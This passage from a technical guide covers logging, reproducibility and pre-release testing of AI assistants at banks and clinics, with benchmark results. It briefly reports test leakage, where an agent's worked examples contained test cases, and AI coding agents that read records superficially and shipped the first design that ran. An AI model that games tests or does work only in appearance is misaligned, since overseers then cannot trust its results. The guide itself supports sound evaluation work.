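Shah and Kathrotia compared logging methods on 240 simulated runs, half of which contained a planted fault. They detected 20 of the 120 faults from a log of tool calls alone and 118 from the full records, with no false alarms in either case. Because they designed both the faults and the records, the 98.3% detection rate is weak evidence about faults that nobody anticipated. When they removed the fields that hold approvals and link saved states together, the share of faults they could trace to the correct step fell from 98.3% to 65%. The records averaged 524 bytes each, excluding the full text of the conversation, which the bank stores separately.

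### Who approved the version that replied

The conversation log may show that version 41 of the instructions was live, but not who approved it. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes a second log for the model's history, from the choice of a base model through training, testing and release to later changes. This log records human decisions alongside technical events. An approval entry identifies the person who decided, the reason, the versions concerned and any conditions. A waiver entry records a permitted exception to a normal control and how long it lasts.

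In one of their hypothetical cases, a bank assistant recommends a mortgage that later proves unsuitable. Investigators would use the date of the conversation to find the model version, the instructions, the group of customers who had access and the people who approved the release. In another, a health system finds that follow-up on abnormal test results was late when clinicians had used an assistant to draft their notes. Here investigators would also want to know how often clinicians accepted a draft almost unchanged.

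Ojewale and colleagues built a small open-source version with a hash-chained log, but they haven't tested it in a real investigation. Nian and colleagues point out that this log doesn't record an agent's tool calls, retries or handovers. A bank needs both logs, with the same version numbers in each so that an investigator can trace a reply to the approval behind it. The logs would show the order of events, but Ojewale and colleagues caution that order doesn't establish cause.

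### How long to keep it

Financial regulators have mostly not written separate retention rules for AI. PYMNTS's *AI Recordkeeping Raises Compliance Questions for Financial Services Firms* (2026) reports on a panel of securities lawyers, compliance executives and technology suppliers, who said that existing recordkeeping rules generally apply whether a person or an AI system did the work. They also said that neither the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) nor FINRA had set AI-specific retention requirements.

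Under SEC Rule 17a-4, US brokers must keep communications about their business for at least three years. They can keep electronic records either in storage that prevents changes or in a system whose audit trail lets an examiner recreate the original after a change or deletion. The rule clearly covers the messages an assistant exchanges with customers, but it is less clear whether it covers retrieved passages or guardrail decisions, which no customer sees. US banks must keep evidence for two years that they complied with the rules on electronic transfers, including those on disputed debit card payments.

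In the UK, firms must generally keep records of complaints for three years, or five for some investment business, but customers can usually take a complaint to the Financial Ombudsman Service up to six years after the event, and sometimes later if they couldn't have known about the problem. A bank that keeps transcripts for six years but deletes prompts and retrieved passages after 90 days could prove in 2030 what its assistant said in 2026, but couldn't find out what went wrong. To run the case again, it would also need the old documents and instructions, as covered in "Reproduce an answer".

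How long to keep a health conversation depends on whether it forms part of the patient's record. A chat about chest pain probably does, while one that only moved an appointment may not. HIPAA, the US health privacy law, requires providers and insurers to keep certain compliance documents for six years, but it sets no period for medical records, which are mostly covered by state law. In England, the NHS generally keeps adult hospital records for eight years after the last treatment and children's until at least their 25th birthday. Once the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems apply, firms must keep those systems' logs for at least six months, but most customer assistants are not classed as high-risk.

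### Full logging against privacy

A log that can settle any dispute is also a detailed file on every customer. The customer who asks "I was in hospital for two months, does that count against me?" has put health information into a bank's records. The prompt may also include his recent payments and address. European and UK data protection law requires firms to collect no more personal data than they need and to keep it no longer than necessary. Nian and colleagues acknowledge this conflict but don't resolve it.

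Ojewale and colleagues recommend logging metadata rather than raw text where possible, with links to fuller records under tighter access, and logging who reads them. This works for investigating a change of version, but the bank still has to keep the message shown to the customer somewhere, because a fingerprint can confirm a copy of the message but can't recreate it.

The fingerprint of a short item can also reveal the item itself. A card's last four digits have only 10,000 possible values, so anyone could hash them all and find the match. Shah and Kathrotia therefore use keyed hashes, which nobody can compute without a secret key, and keep the full text in encrypted or restricted storage.

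Encryption also lets the bank disclose part of a log. In the system Bindschaedler and colleagues built, each event has its own key. An auditor investigating three events out of a thousand receives three keys and can check that those events belong to the original log without reading the other 997.

Removing an entry from a hash chain breaks the chain, so Kodathala's design erases only the encrypted content and keeps the entry and its fingerprint. The chain then still verifies. Destroying the key to the content has a similar effect, if no other key can recreate it. In Bindschaedler and colleagues' system, software derives each event's key from a key for the whole batch, so the bank would have to destroy or replace the batch key too. Giving each conversation an independent key would be simpler.

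Bindschaedler and colleagues don't claim that this satisfies European law, and the remaining metadata may still identify a person. Customers' right to erasure has exceptions for legal duties and legal claims, so a bank can often keep what it needs while a dispute is possible. It should decide for each field which exception applies and when it ends. The confirmation to block a card may be worth keeping for six years, but the remark about the hospital may not be, unless the customer's claim depends on why he reported late.

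## Reproduce an answer

Suppose the bank has kept everything it needs to replay the disputed conversation. An investigator replays it, and this time the assistant gives the correct deadline. The investigator can't tell whether someone has fixed the fault or it just didn't recur.

Some of this variation comes from sampling, since the log shows a temperature of 0.2. An investigator can repeat the random picks by reusing the seed, the number that starts the random number generator. But even at a temperature of zero, the same prompt can produce different answers.

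### Why temperature zero is not enough

Computers round the result of each addition to a limited number of digits, so the order of the additions can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4. Working from left to right, it gets 100.4, which rounds to 100, and the same thing happens with each further 0.4. If it adds the numbers in pairs instead, the second pair makes 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101:

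$$((100 + 0.4) + 0.4) + 0.4 \rightarrow 100$$

$$(100 + 0.4) + (0.4 + 0.4) \rightarrow 101$$

The exact total is 101.2. Models usually add with more digits than this, so the differences are far smaller, but generating a single token takes billions of additions.

The order in which numbers are added depends on how the server divides the work within its GPU, the chip that runs the model. To save time, servers process several customers' requests together in a batch. In an example from *CORUN* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a GPU that has one row of four numbers to add splits the row between two processors, which add a pair each. When it has four rows, it gives each processor whole rows to add from left to right. A customer's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the assistant at that moment.

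*Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes other conditions that can change the arithmetic. A server may split a long prompt into chunks of different sizes. It may reuse stored results from an earlier request that began with the same text, or recompute them. It also processes prompt text differently from text it generates token by token. In some mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their parts, the choice of parts can also depend on the other requests in the batch.

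At a temperature of zero, a rounding difference changes the reply only if two tokens have almost the same score. In the earlier example, "13" scored 5 and "18" scored 3, a difference far too large for rounding to reverse. A near-tie is more likely between "Tell" and "Report" as the first word. But if rounding changes that word, the model continues from a different opening, so the rest of the reply may differ too, including whether it mentions reporting promptly.

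In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests through Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, first one at a time and then in changing batches. Replies typically matched for hundreds of tokens before the first difference, but most diverged almost at once after it. A 40-token reply about a deadline would therefore usually come out the same, while a long explanation often wouldn't.

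### Whether larger models are less repeatable

Khatchadourian and Franco (2025), in *LLM Output Drift*, concluded that larger models produce less repeatable outputs. They tested five models on three financial tasks at two temperatures, running each combination 16 times, for 480 runs in all. The tasks were answering questions about US banks' annual reports, writing database queries and writing short client messages. The table shows the share of identical outputs at a temperature of zero.

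| Model | Where it ran | Questions | Queries | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Ollama, on a local computer | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Granite 3 8B | watsonx, IBM's cloud service | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | watsonx | 75% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral Medium | watsonx | 56% | 100% | 88% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | watsonx | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% |

The gap between the smallest models and the largest is too wide to be due to chance, since 12.5% is only two runs out of 16. A perfect score does not establish a true rate of 100%, because 16 identical runs are also consistent with a rate of about 81%. Both researchers work for IBM, which makes Granite and runs watsonx.

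Model size doesn't explain these results well. Llama has almost ten times as many parameters as Qwen but matched it on two of the three tasks. Mistral Medium, which the study lists as smaller than Llama, did worse on two. GPT-OSS was more repeatable on database queries at a temperature of 0.2 (31%) than at zero, which suggests that something other than temperature caused its variation.

The study can't separate the effect of model size from the effect of how each model was run. Qwen ran on a different system from the rest, and the published results vary the number of simultaneous requests only for Qwen. Granite shared a cloud service with GPT-OSS and still scored 100%, so the service can't be the whole explanation, but the two models' requests may have been batched differently. GPT-OSS also has a mixture-of-experts design. Khatchadourian and Franco blame batch effects in one passage and the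 architecture of large models in another.

Other tests show that small models can vary and that variation in large ones can be prevented. Qin and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B, run in the normal mode of a popular serving program, produced different scores in 119 of 296 comparisons when the batch changed. Zhao and colleagues got identical outputs from two much larger models, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3, by controlling how the server formed its batches, but they tested only 32 prompts per model, with at most eight tokens per reply.

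Size may still affect how often a rounding difference changes a token. Zhao and colleagues also generated text in changing batches and discarded tokens that didn't survive a recalculation in a fixed order. They discarded 18% of tokens from Qwen3-8B, 24% from the 32B version and 45% from a mixture-of-experts version with 30B parameters. Most likely, batching causes the differences, and a model's design and, to a lesser extent, its size affect how often they change a token. A bank should therefore test the model it plans to use on the system that will run it, under realistic traffic, instead of choosing by size.

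### What deterministic inference means

Inference means running a trained model to get an answer. Qin and colleagues call inference deterministic if two requests with the same prompt and the same starting state of the random number generator always get exactly the same scores and tokens. If one run stops after 20 tokens and the other after 40, the first 20 must match. The model, software and hardware stay fixed, but the batch, the way the prompt is split and the use of stored results may vary. Because the random number generator starts from the same state, a bank can keep a temperature of 0.2 and still get repeatable answers.

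vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for serving language models, have modes meant to achieve this. Qin and colleagues tested each mode with two methods of computing attention, the step in which a model relates each token to earlier ones. With Llama 3.1 8B, three of the four combinations matched in all 784 comparisons. With Gemma 3 4B, a smaller model, none of the four passed any category in full:

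| Deterministic mode, with attention method | Different batch | Prompt split differently | Text read instead of generated | Stored results reused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM, FlashAttention 3 | 193 of 296 | 0 of 90 | 5 of 384 | 11 of 14 |
| vLLM, Triton | 242 of 296 | 0 of 90 | 192 of 384 | 13 of 14 |
| SGLang, FlashAttention 3 | 206 of 296 | 70 of 90 | 5 of 384 | 10 of 14 |
| SGLang, Triton | 256 of 296 | 70 of 90 | 3 of 384 | 9 of 14 |

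One cause was that FlashAttention 3's method of calculation depended partly on the length of the longest text in the batch. If one customer pastes in a long complaint, the arithmetic can change for everyone else in that batch.

The comparison between reading and generating text matters most for a replay. In the original conversation, the model generated its first reply and may have kept the stored results for the second. An investigator who replays the second reply usually pastes in the whole transcript, so the model reads its first reply as part of the prompt. The only combination that failed with Llama was in this test, where it matched in only 3 of 384 comparisons.

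These figures overstate how often customers would see a different answer. A pair failed if any score differed, even in the last digit, and most such differences don't change the chosen token. The prompts were also random tokens, not customer questions. But a bank that wants exact replays can't rely on a mode's name and should run these four comparisons on its own model.

### A machine-checked proof

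Qin and colleagues also built Vosti, a serving program, and proved that it meets their definition. One part of the proof uses a checking program to show that, for each calculation on the GPU, a request gets the same operations in the same order whether it runs alone or in a batch. The other part shows that any stored result the scheduling software reuses equals what the model would have computed afresh from the same text.

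If two requests have the same text and the same random state, they get the same scores, so the software picks the same token. Both requests then have the same text and random state for the next token, so that token matches too, and so on until one of them stops. Vosti also matched in all 5,488 test comparisons, across seven models with up to 31 billion parameters.

The proof assumes, among other things, that the compiler and the GPU work as expected and that no calculation in the attention step produces an infinite value. Vosti runs on a single GPU and doesn't support mixture-of-experts models, which rules out many of the largest models. The guarantee no longer holds if the bank changes the GPU type or compiler version.

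### What repeatable answers cost

The usual way to make answers repeatable is a batch-invariant mode, which adds numbers in the same order whatever the size of the batch. The GPU then can't use its fastest method for each batch. Three newer systems try to avoid some of this loss:

- LLM-42 generates tokens at full speed, recalculates them in groups of fixed size and discards any that don't match.
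- CoRun reads each prompt on its own, then fills every batch with dummy entries to a fixed size, such as 256.
- Vosti fixes the method for each calculation in advance and chooses settings that favour generating text over reading it.

Alves, Stephens and colleagues (2026), in *EigenAI*, describe a commercial service that uses its own fixed-order calculations on a single type of GPU. The published costs have different baselines:

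| System | Result | Measured against | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGLang's deterministic mode | 24–36% less throughput; 56% less when one request in 11 needed determinism | SGLang's normal mode | Gond and colleagues |
| LLM-42 | Within 3%, when one request in 11 needed determinism | SGLang's normal mode | Gond and colleagues |
| vLLM's batch-invariant mode | Up to 74% less throughput | vLLM's normal mode | Zhao and colleagues |
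| CoRun | 15–324% more throughput | vLLM's batch-invariant mode | Zhao and colleagues |
| Vosti | 1.36–3.19 times the speed when generating text | vLLM's batch-invariant mode | Qin and colleagues |
| EigenAI | 1.8% slower | An engine using Nvidia's standard maths library | Alves and colleagues |

A system can be much faster than a slow baseline and still be slow. If the normal mode answers 100 questions a second and the batch-invariant mode answers 26, a system twice as fast as the batch-invariant mode answers 52, about half the normal rate. Vosti was slower than both programs' normal modes and SGLang's deterministic mode. EigenAI's 1.8% slowdown appears to be the smallest, but its developers didn't compare it with vLLM or SGLang, so the figure doesn't show how much speed a bank would lose by switching from either.

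The best choice also depends on traffic. CoRun suits a busy server, because real requests then fill most of its fixed-size batch. In a test with only one active request, it was slower than vLLM's batch-invariant mode once the batch size exceeded 64, a drawback for a bank's chat service overnight, when few customers are using it. LLM-42 adds little overhead when few requests need determinism. When all of them do, the evidence conflicts. Gond and colleagues found it faster than SGLang's deterministic mode in all but one workload, while Zhao and colleagues found it slower than even vLLM's batch-invariant mode.

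LLM-42 lets the bank choose determinism for each request, but the bank doesn't know in advance which conversations will end in a dispute. The bank could switch determinism on for fraud reports, payment deadlines and anything that leads to a tool call, and leave it off for questions about opening hours. It couldn't then replay a disputed conversation about opening hours exactly, which is a reasonable risk if little money depends on those answers.

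### Replaying an agent

When the assistant can call tools, there is more to compare across replays. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) presents the Determinism-Faithfulness Assurance Harness (DFAH), which distinguishes several levels of comparison: the final decision, which tools the agent called, in what order, with what inputs and with what results. For example, the card assistant might open a dispute in every replay but check the card type in only some.

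The bank also has to decide what happens when the assistant calls a tool during a rerun. In a live rerun, the tools return current data, so the assistant might find the card already blocked or file a second dispute. A controlled replay uses frozen data or recorded results instead. It needs a rule for calls the original run never made, and the simulated accounts must start in the same state each time.

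Khatchadourian analysed 2,957 recorded runs of agents on two invented tasks, sorting compliance alerts and handling errors in financial data. Claude Sonnet 4, a model from May 2025, reached the same decision in all three runs for 84% of the data-error cases, but called the same tools in the same order for only 26%. In one case, a record contained a negative trade price. The model decided to quarantine the record in all three runs, but called the tool that alerts a person only in the first.

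The 84% may overstate the model's consistency. The software recorded "quarantine" by default when it couldn't find a decision in the output, and the logs don't show how often this happened. Khatchadourian reports in *DFAH-Bench* (2026) that quarantine was also the most common decision in 49 of the 50 cases. An agent that almost always gives the same answer will score high on consistency even if it ignores the details of the case. The runs used the supplier's default temperature, not zero, so they don't show how repeatable the model could be.

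GPT-OSS 20B showed the opposite pattern, repeating its order of tool calls in 92% of compliance cases but its decision in only 86%. A bank that compares only the decisions or only the tool calls will therefore miss some changes.

The number of runs matters as well. Suppose an agent chooses one decision with a probability of 0.9 and another with a probability of 0.1, independently each time. The chance that all $k$ runs agree is

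$$0.9^k + 0.1^k$$

For three runs this is 0.729 + 0.001, or 73%. For eight runs it is about 43%, although the agent hasn't changed. The study ran each case three times on supplier-hosted models and eight times on local models. GPT-OSS 20B also scored 84% on the data-error task, but over eight runs. If every case were equally variable, a model that scored 84% over three runs would score only about 63% over eight, so the two 84% scores are not comparable. A bank comparing suppliers should use the same number of runs for each.

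### Results for newer models

On 23 July 2026, Khatchadourian ran GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 three times on each of 100 cases from the same two kinds of task. *DFAH-Bench* reports the share of runs that match the most common result. If two of three runs agree, the case scores 67% on this measure and zero on the stricter earlier one.

| What the runs had in common | GPT-5.6 Terra | Claude Sonnet 5 |
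|---|---|---|
| Decision | 95% | 94% |
| Tools, in order | 69% | 67% |
| Tools, inputs and results, in order | 52% | 45% |

On the same measure, the older Claude Sonnet 4 scored 94% for decisions and 73% for the order of tools. These scores give no sign that the newer model is more repeatable, but because the settings differed, they don't show that it is less repeatable either. A bank using a later model would have to repeat the test.

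Some differences in inputs matter more than others. In one case, Claude Sonnet 5 called the same four tools in the same order in all three runs. One run searched the history of past fixes with a phrase that found nothing, while the other two found a record of 50 similar cases. All three reached the same decision, but one did so without that evidence. The runs also worded their reasons for alerting a person differently, which counts as a mismatch but may make no practical difference.

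Logs can also agree when entries are missing. In another test, Khatchadourian deleted the first tool call from the records of 48 runs, and the records still agreed perfectly because they all had the same gap. Comparing them with a second record, made as each tool finished, revealed all 48 deletions.

Agents gave much more repeatable results when they had less freedom. Two small local models, Gemma 4 E4B and Qwen 3.5, ran eight times on each of 50 cases that all required the same four lookups. Apart from one case with formatting failures, every run of a case produced the same text, decision and tool calls. A bank can apply this to the card assistant by fixing the order of its lookups in code.

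### When a supplier hosts the model

A bank that buys access to a hosted model usually can't control the GPU, the serving software or how requests are batched. It can still request an exact model version, set the temperature and seed, and log each request as sent. In Khatchadourian's older runs, the logs recorded a temperature of zero for the Claude models, although the requests hadn't set one. An investigator who trusted those logs would have replayed the cases at the wrong setting. A seed is worth sending, but it doesn't guarantee the same answer from a remote service.

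In the contract, the bank can also ask for a deterministic mode that it can switch on for individual requests, like the one in LLM-42, or a replay service run by the supplier. The replay service could work like EigenAI, which issues a signed receipt with each reply. The receipt contains fingerprints of the request and the output, the seed, and details of the GPU and software. An auditor checks a reply by running the request again in the same environment and comparing the outputs.

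In tests by Alves and colleagues, who work for the company behind EigenAI, all 10,000 runs on two machines with Nvidia H100 GPUs matched. No runs matched between the H100 and the older A100. A supplier that promises replays for six years therefore has to keep both the model and the same type of GPU available. Replay is impossible once the supplier has retired the model, a problem covered in "Control changes to the assistant".

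A bank can also run a model with downloadable weights on its own hardware, which lets it control everything described in this section but makes it responsible for the servers.

If none of this is practical, the bank can replay a case many times and count the wrong answers. For example, if an investigator runs the disputed prompt 200 times with the original passages and 14 replies give a deadline counted from the statement date, the error rate is about 7%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4% to 11%. If 2,000 other customers asked similar questions while the assistant was using those passages, about 140 of them may have received the same wrong answer. If none of the 200 replies were wrong, the error rate under the replayed conditions would probably be below 1.5%, but the transcript would still be evidence of what the assistant told the customer.

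The bank should compare the facts in the replies as well as their wording. Khatchadourian and Franco do this by extracting citations and numbers, but they treat numbers within 5% of each other as equal. That may be acceptable for a profit figure, but 5% of a 13-month deadline is about 20 days, and a customer misled by that much could lose the refund. Dates and deadlines therefore have to match exactly.

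### When a repeatable answer is wrong

An assistant that always gives the wrong deadline is perfectly repeatable. Qin and colleagues point out that a serving program that returns zero for every score would also meet their definition. Khatchadourian and Franco recommend 7–8B models for all regulated tasks because their outputs were identical, but acknowledge that they did not measure correctness. A bank that followed this advice without testing the answers might replace an occasionally wrong model with one that repeats the same error every time.

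In *DFAH-Bench*, Khatchadourian tested two guardrails that decide whether a banking assistant may carry out an action. One used a generative model, DeepSeek v4.1 Flash, and the other used Jev, a model that picks from a fixed list of answers. Both guardrails judged each of 108 invented situations three times, and Khatchadourian compared their answers with explicit rules.

| Measure | DeepSeek v4.1 Flash | Jev |
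|---|---|---|
| Agreement between repeated answers | 93% | 99% |
| Answers that matched the rules | 83% | 55% |
| Situations with the wrong answer all three times | 9 | 46 |
| Actions allowed although evidence was missing | 6 of 107 | 36 of 108 |

A bank should prefer the other guardrail, even though Jev looks better on repeatability alone, because Jev's consistency does not help a customer when it wrongly refuses the same request three times in a row.

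Repeatability is still useful for fixing errors. At the earlier rate of one wrong deadline in 800 replies, an investigator would need 800 replays on average to see the error once. After a repair, the investigator would need about 2,400 error-free replays to be 95% confident that the rate had fallen below one in 800. With deterministic inference and a recorded seed, one replay reproduces the error, and a second, run after the repair, shows whether that answer has changed.

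That second replay covers only one prompt. Two customers who ask about the deadline in different words, or whose accounts show different payments, can get different answers even from a fully deterministic assistant. To make sure both receive the correct deadline, the bank has to calculate and insert it in code, or test many wordings and count the errors.

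## Test the assistant before release

The bank cannot test every conversation a generative assistant might have, so it has to estimate the failure rate from a sample. If the sample contains no failures, the rate is probably below a limit that depends on the sample size.

### How many clean tests are enough

Suppose the assistant fails in a fraction $p$ of conversations, and each test is an independent random draw from the conversations customers will have. One test is clean with probability $1-p$, so all $n$ tests are clean with probability $(1-p)^n$. If this probability is under 5% for some failure rate, a clean result makes that rate implausible. The highest rate that the bank can't rule out in this way satisfies

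$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

Taking logarithms gives $n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$. For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three, and $3/n$ is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate.

| Tests, all clean | Upper bound on the failure rate | Bad conversations in a million, at the bound |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
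| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 |

An assistant that passes all 3,000 tests may therefore still give a bad answer to 1,000 customers in a million. To show that the rate is below 1 in 100,000, the bank needs about 300,000 tests with no failures. A single failure raises the bound from $3/n$ to about $4.7/n$, so the bank would then need about 4,700 tests to support the same 0.1% limit.

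Drug regulators have the same problem with side effects that never appeared in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes the rule of three as a regulatory requirement for setting an upper limit on such risks. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm, as well as how many patients they studied, before relying on a count of zero. A bank should likewise ask how thoroughly the people or software checked its 3,000 conversations before marking them as clean.

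Measuring a rare failure rate takes far more tests than showing that it is low. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) calculates that estimating a rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error of a tenth of that rate takes about 10 million samples. The paper proposes a method that needs fewer samples because it learns where failures cluster and samples more heavily there. It tests the method only on school maths problems with three small models, so the reduction for customer conversations is unknown, but the idea of testing most where failures are likely still applies.

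### When customers differ from testers

The bound applies only to the mix of conversations the bank tested. Suppose the assistant never fails on plain questions about the reporting deadline, but fails 2% of the time when the customer mentions a complication, such as a stay in hospital. If the testers ask 3,000 questions, all of them plain, the bound is 0.1%. But if 10% of customers mention a complication, the true rate is 0.2%, twice the bound. Asking more plain questions would make the bound more misleading, because it would fall while the true rate stayed the same.

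Banks often test assistants with simulated customers, which are language models told to play a customer with a particular problem. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared simulated customers with people on τ-bench, a widely used benchmark of customer-service tasks for airlines and shops. They recruited 451 people to play the customers in 165 tasks, then ran the same assistant, built on GPT-5.2, with 31 simulators. The assistant succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers.

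The simulators were easier to serve than people. Only 1% of messages from GPT-4o, one of the simulators, were short, compared with 29% of people's, and 49% were polite, compared with 15% of people's. Simulators also tended to give names, email addresses and order numbers at once, while people waited to be asked. *UserProxyBench* (2026) describes a simulated customer who supplies a phone number before the assistant requests it, which removes the step the task was meant to test. The people in the study by Zhou and colleagues were paid participants acting a part, so customers who have actually lost money may be even harder to serve.

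*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that simulated users made an assistant look better than it was on moderately difficult tasks and worse on hard ones. Changing the simulator shifted the assistant's success rate by up to nine percentage points. The simulators represented speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English least well, so a bank could miss failures that mainly affect those customers.

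Simulators are still useful for running thousands of conversations cheaply. The bank should also replay real opening messages from its own chat logs, and have people complete some of the same cases to see whether the failure rates agree.

### Write the policy as checkable rules

"Handle fraud reports properly" is too vague to test. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CXBench*, turned regulations into 53 rule cards for testing customer-service agents. Each card names the legal source, the required behaviour, the evidence that should appear in the record and how to check it. For the UK debit card example, a bank might write these:

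| Required behaviour | When it applies | Evidence | Checked by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the customer to report promptly, and within 13 months of the debit date | Customer asks about the deadline | Both conditions in the text shown | Code for the date; a reviewer for the wording |
| Open a dispute | Customer reports a payment they did not make | Reference number from the dispute system | Code |
| Block a card only after the customer confirms | Any block | Confirmation logged before the block, for the same card | Code |
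| Do not promise a refund | Every conversation | No sentence that predicts the outcome | A reviewer |

Next, the bank builds test cases according to risk. If only 2% of conversations are fraud reports, a random sample of 3,000 contains about 60. Even if all 60 go well, the upper bound on the failure rate for fraud reports is 5%. The bank therefore needs a separate, larger set of fraud reports that includes vague wording, two payments of the same amount, customers who own both types of card, and real complaints from earlier customers. An insurer would do the same for claims, and a clinic for patients who mention chest pain while booking an appointment. To estimate the overall failure rate, the bank weights each group's failure rate by its share of real traffic.

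A person should complete every test case before the assistant tries it, because test sets contain mistakes. *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese version of τ-bench, reports that the original still contains unsolvable tasks and tasks with no fixed correct answer, despite revisions.

### Repeat each case

Because answers can vary between runs, the bank should run each case several times at the settings it will use with customers. Repeats don't replace new cases, however. If 3,000 clean tests consist of 100 cases run 30 times each, they are good evidence about those 100 cases, but for other cases they are closer to 100 independent tests, which give a bound of 3%. If inference is deterministic, repeating an identical prompt adds nothing, so the bank should vary the wording instead.

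A common way to report repeated tests is pass^k, the probability that the assistant succeeds in all $k$ attempts at a case. If the bank runs a case $n$ times and $c$ runs succeed, the estimate is the share of all possible groups of $k$ runs that contain only successes:

$$\text{pass}^k = \binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

Suppose the assistant opens a dispute correctly in seven of eight runs. There are 70 ways to choose four of those runs, and 35 of them exclude the failed run, so pass^4 is 50% although pass^1 is 87.5%. The bank then averages these figures over all its cases. A single customer cares about pass^1, but pass^4 is the chance that four customers with the same problem all get proper service.

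Comparing the two scores also helps show whether failures are limited to particular cases. Two assistants might each succeed in 90% of attempts. If one has a 10% chance of failing on each attempt, whatever the case, its pass^4 is 0.9⁴, or 66%. If the other always fails on the same tenth of cases and succeeds on the rest, its pass^4 is 90%. The bank can send that tenth to a person, but it can't do the same for failures that could occur in any conversation.

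### Set the threshold and hide some cases

The bank should decide what counts as a pass before it sees any results, and set stricter limits for worse failures. It might require no missed fraud reports in 3,000 tests, but allow up to 1% of replies to be clumsy if they are correct. Multiplying each failure rate by the expected number of conversations gives the expected number of incidents. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) applies this calculation to 9,000 outputs per model from 90 prompts, and repeats it under three definitions of failure, from harmful outputs alone to a broad one that includes gibberish. The bank should choose its definition in advance, because a disappointing result would otherwise create pressure to narrow it.

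Some test cases should stay hidden from everyone who builds the assistant, including the supplier. If developers repair the assistant until it passes a known set, passing that set is weak evidence of how it will handle new conversations. Test cases can also leak by accident. In December 2025, all results for one agent were removed from *TAU-bench Airline*, a public leaderboard page hosted at Princeton University, because the agent's file of worked examples contained test cases. Tests should also be hidden when software builds the assistant. In Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues' *$\tau^\tau$-Bench* (2026), AI coding agents build a customer-service agent from a firm's records, and simulated users hidden from the coding agents then test it. The coding agents tended to read the records superficially and deliver the first design that ran.

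Even a hidden test set gives weaker evidence when a team can attempt it repeatedly. An assistant with a true failure rate of 0.1% has a 5% chance of passing 3,000 tests without a failure. If a team submits 20 versions with this failure rate, and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. The bank should log every attempt and use fresh cases for the final one. Re-testing after an update also needs fresh cases, and "Control changes to the assistant" covers that re-testing.

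### How well current models follow policy

Public benchmarks give a rough idea of how an assistant will perform in a bank's own tests. Sierra, which sells customer-service agents, launched τ-bench in June 2024. In each task, a simulated customer makes a request, the agent uses tools under a written policy, and software compares the final database with the correct one. Sierra's *τ-knowledge* reports that leading models routinely score above 80% on the airline, retail and telecom tasks.

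The banking version is much harder. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) gives agents 698 documents from an invented financial firm and 97 tasks, each requiring an average of 18.6 documents and 9.5 tool calls. In one task, a customer who has lost a wallet asks the agent to freeze a card, but the policy for that card, given its recent transactions, requires the agent to cancel it. Some tools are mentioned only in the documents, so an agent that doesn't find the right page can't use them.

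When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best model, GPT-5.2, passed 25.5% of tasks. Even when the researchers gave agents the right documents, the best score was 39.7%, so search was only part of the difficulty. Later that year, Sierra measured 37.4% for GPT-5.5. Its pass^4, the share of tasks passed on all four attempts, was 20.6%. If every task were equally hard, it would have been about 2%, so the model handled some tasks reliably and failed most of the others.

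The highest scores have since passed 50%. Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, an independent run of these tasks, ranks Qwen3.8 Max first at 51.3%, followed by Grok 4.6 at 50.7% and Muse Spark 1.3 at 50.5%. There are 97 tasks, so the gap between first and third is less than one task, and a bank has no reason to choose among these models by rank. It matters more that the top score has roughly doubled within a year. A model that fails almost half of such tasks still shouldn't handle them without close control, though many real requests are simpler.

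An assistant can update a database correctly without following the required procedure. Yu and colleagues scored the database outcome and the procedure separately on 120 tasks in six sectors. In one task, a US bank requires customers who report a dispute by phone to confirm it in writing. US law then obliges the bank to tell the customer about this requirement and give an address. An agent that files the dispute but omits this notice gets the right outcome but fails on procedure.

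| Tasks | Runs | Right outcome | Right outcome and process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 140 | 94.3% | 5.7% |
| Healthcare | 140 | 13.6% | 2.1% |
| All six sectors | 840 | 69.3% | 13.8% |

In insurance, agents broke one rule about the order of steps in 47 runs that had reached the right outcome. The best of the seven models, GLM-5.1, passed both the outcome and process checks in 21.7% of runs, and GPT-5.4 did so in 20.8%. Both models are older than those a bank would now consider, so current pass rates may be higher. The more lasting lesson is that agents can reach the right outcome without following the right process. A bank that checked only its dispute records would have rated the banking agents at 94%.

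These pass rates also depend on strict scoring, in which one failed item fails the whole run. Yu and colleagues scored 120 conversations in which GPT-5.4 could submit requests itself, and only 0.8% passed both checks. When they removed the checks on how it submitted requests, 18.3% of the same conversations passed. Software engineers, not lawyers, reviewed how the rule cards interpreted the regulations, so the results don't establish how often the agents broke the law. (One of the researchers works for Genesys, which sells contact-centre software and helped to fund the work.)

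The closest test for health advice, as opposed to procedure, is OpenAI's HealthBench, which grades 5,000 health conversations against criteria written by physicians. A clinic would need to test both advice and procedure, since an assistant can give sound advice about chest pain and still fail to transfer the patient.

### Let another model do the scoring

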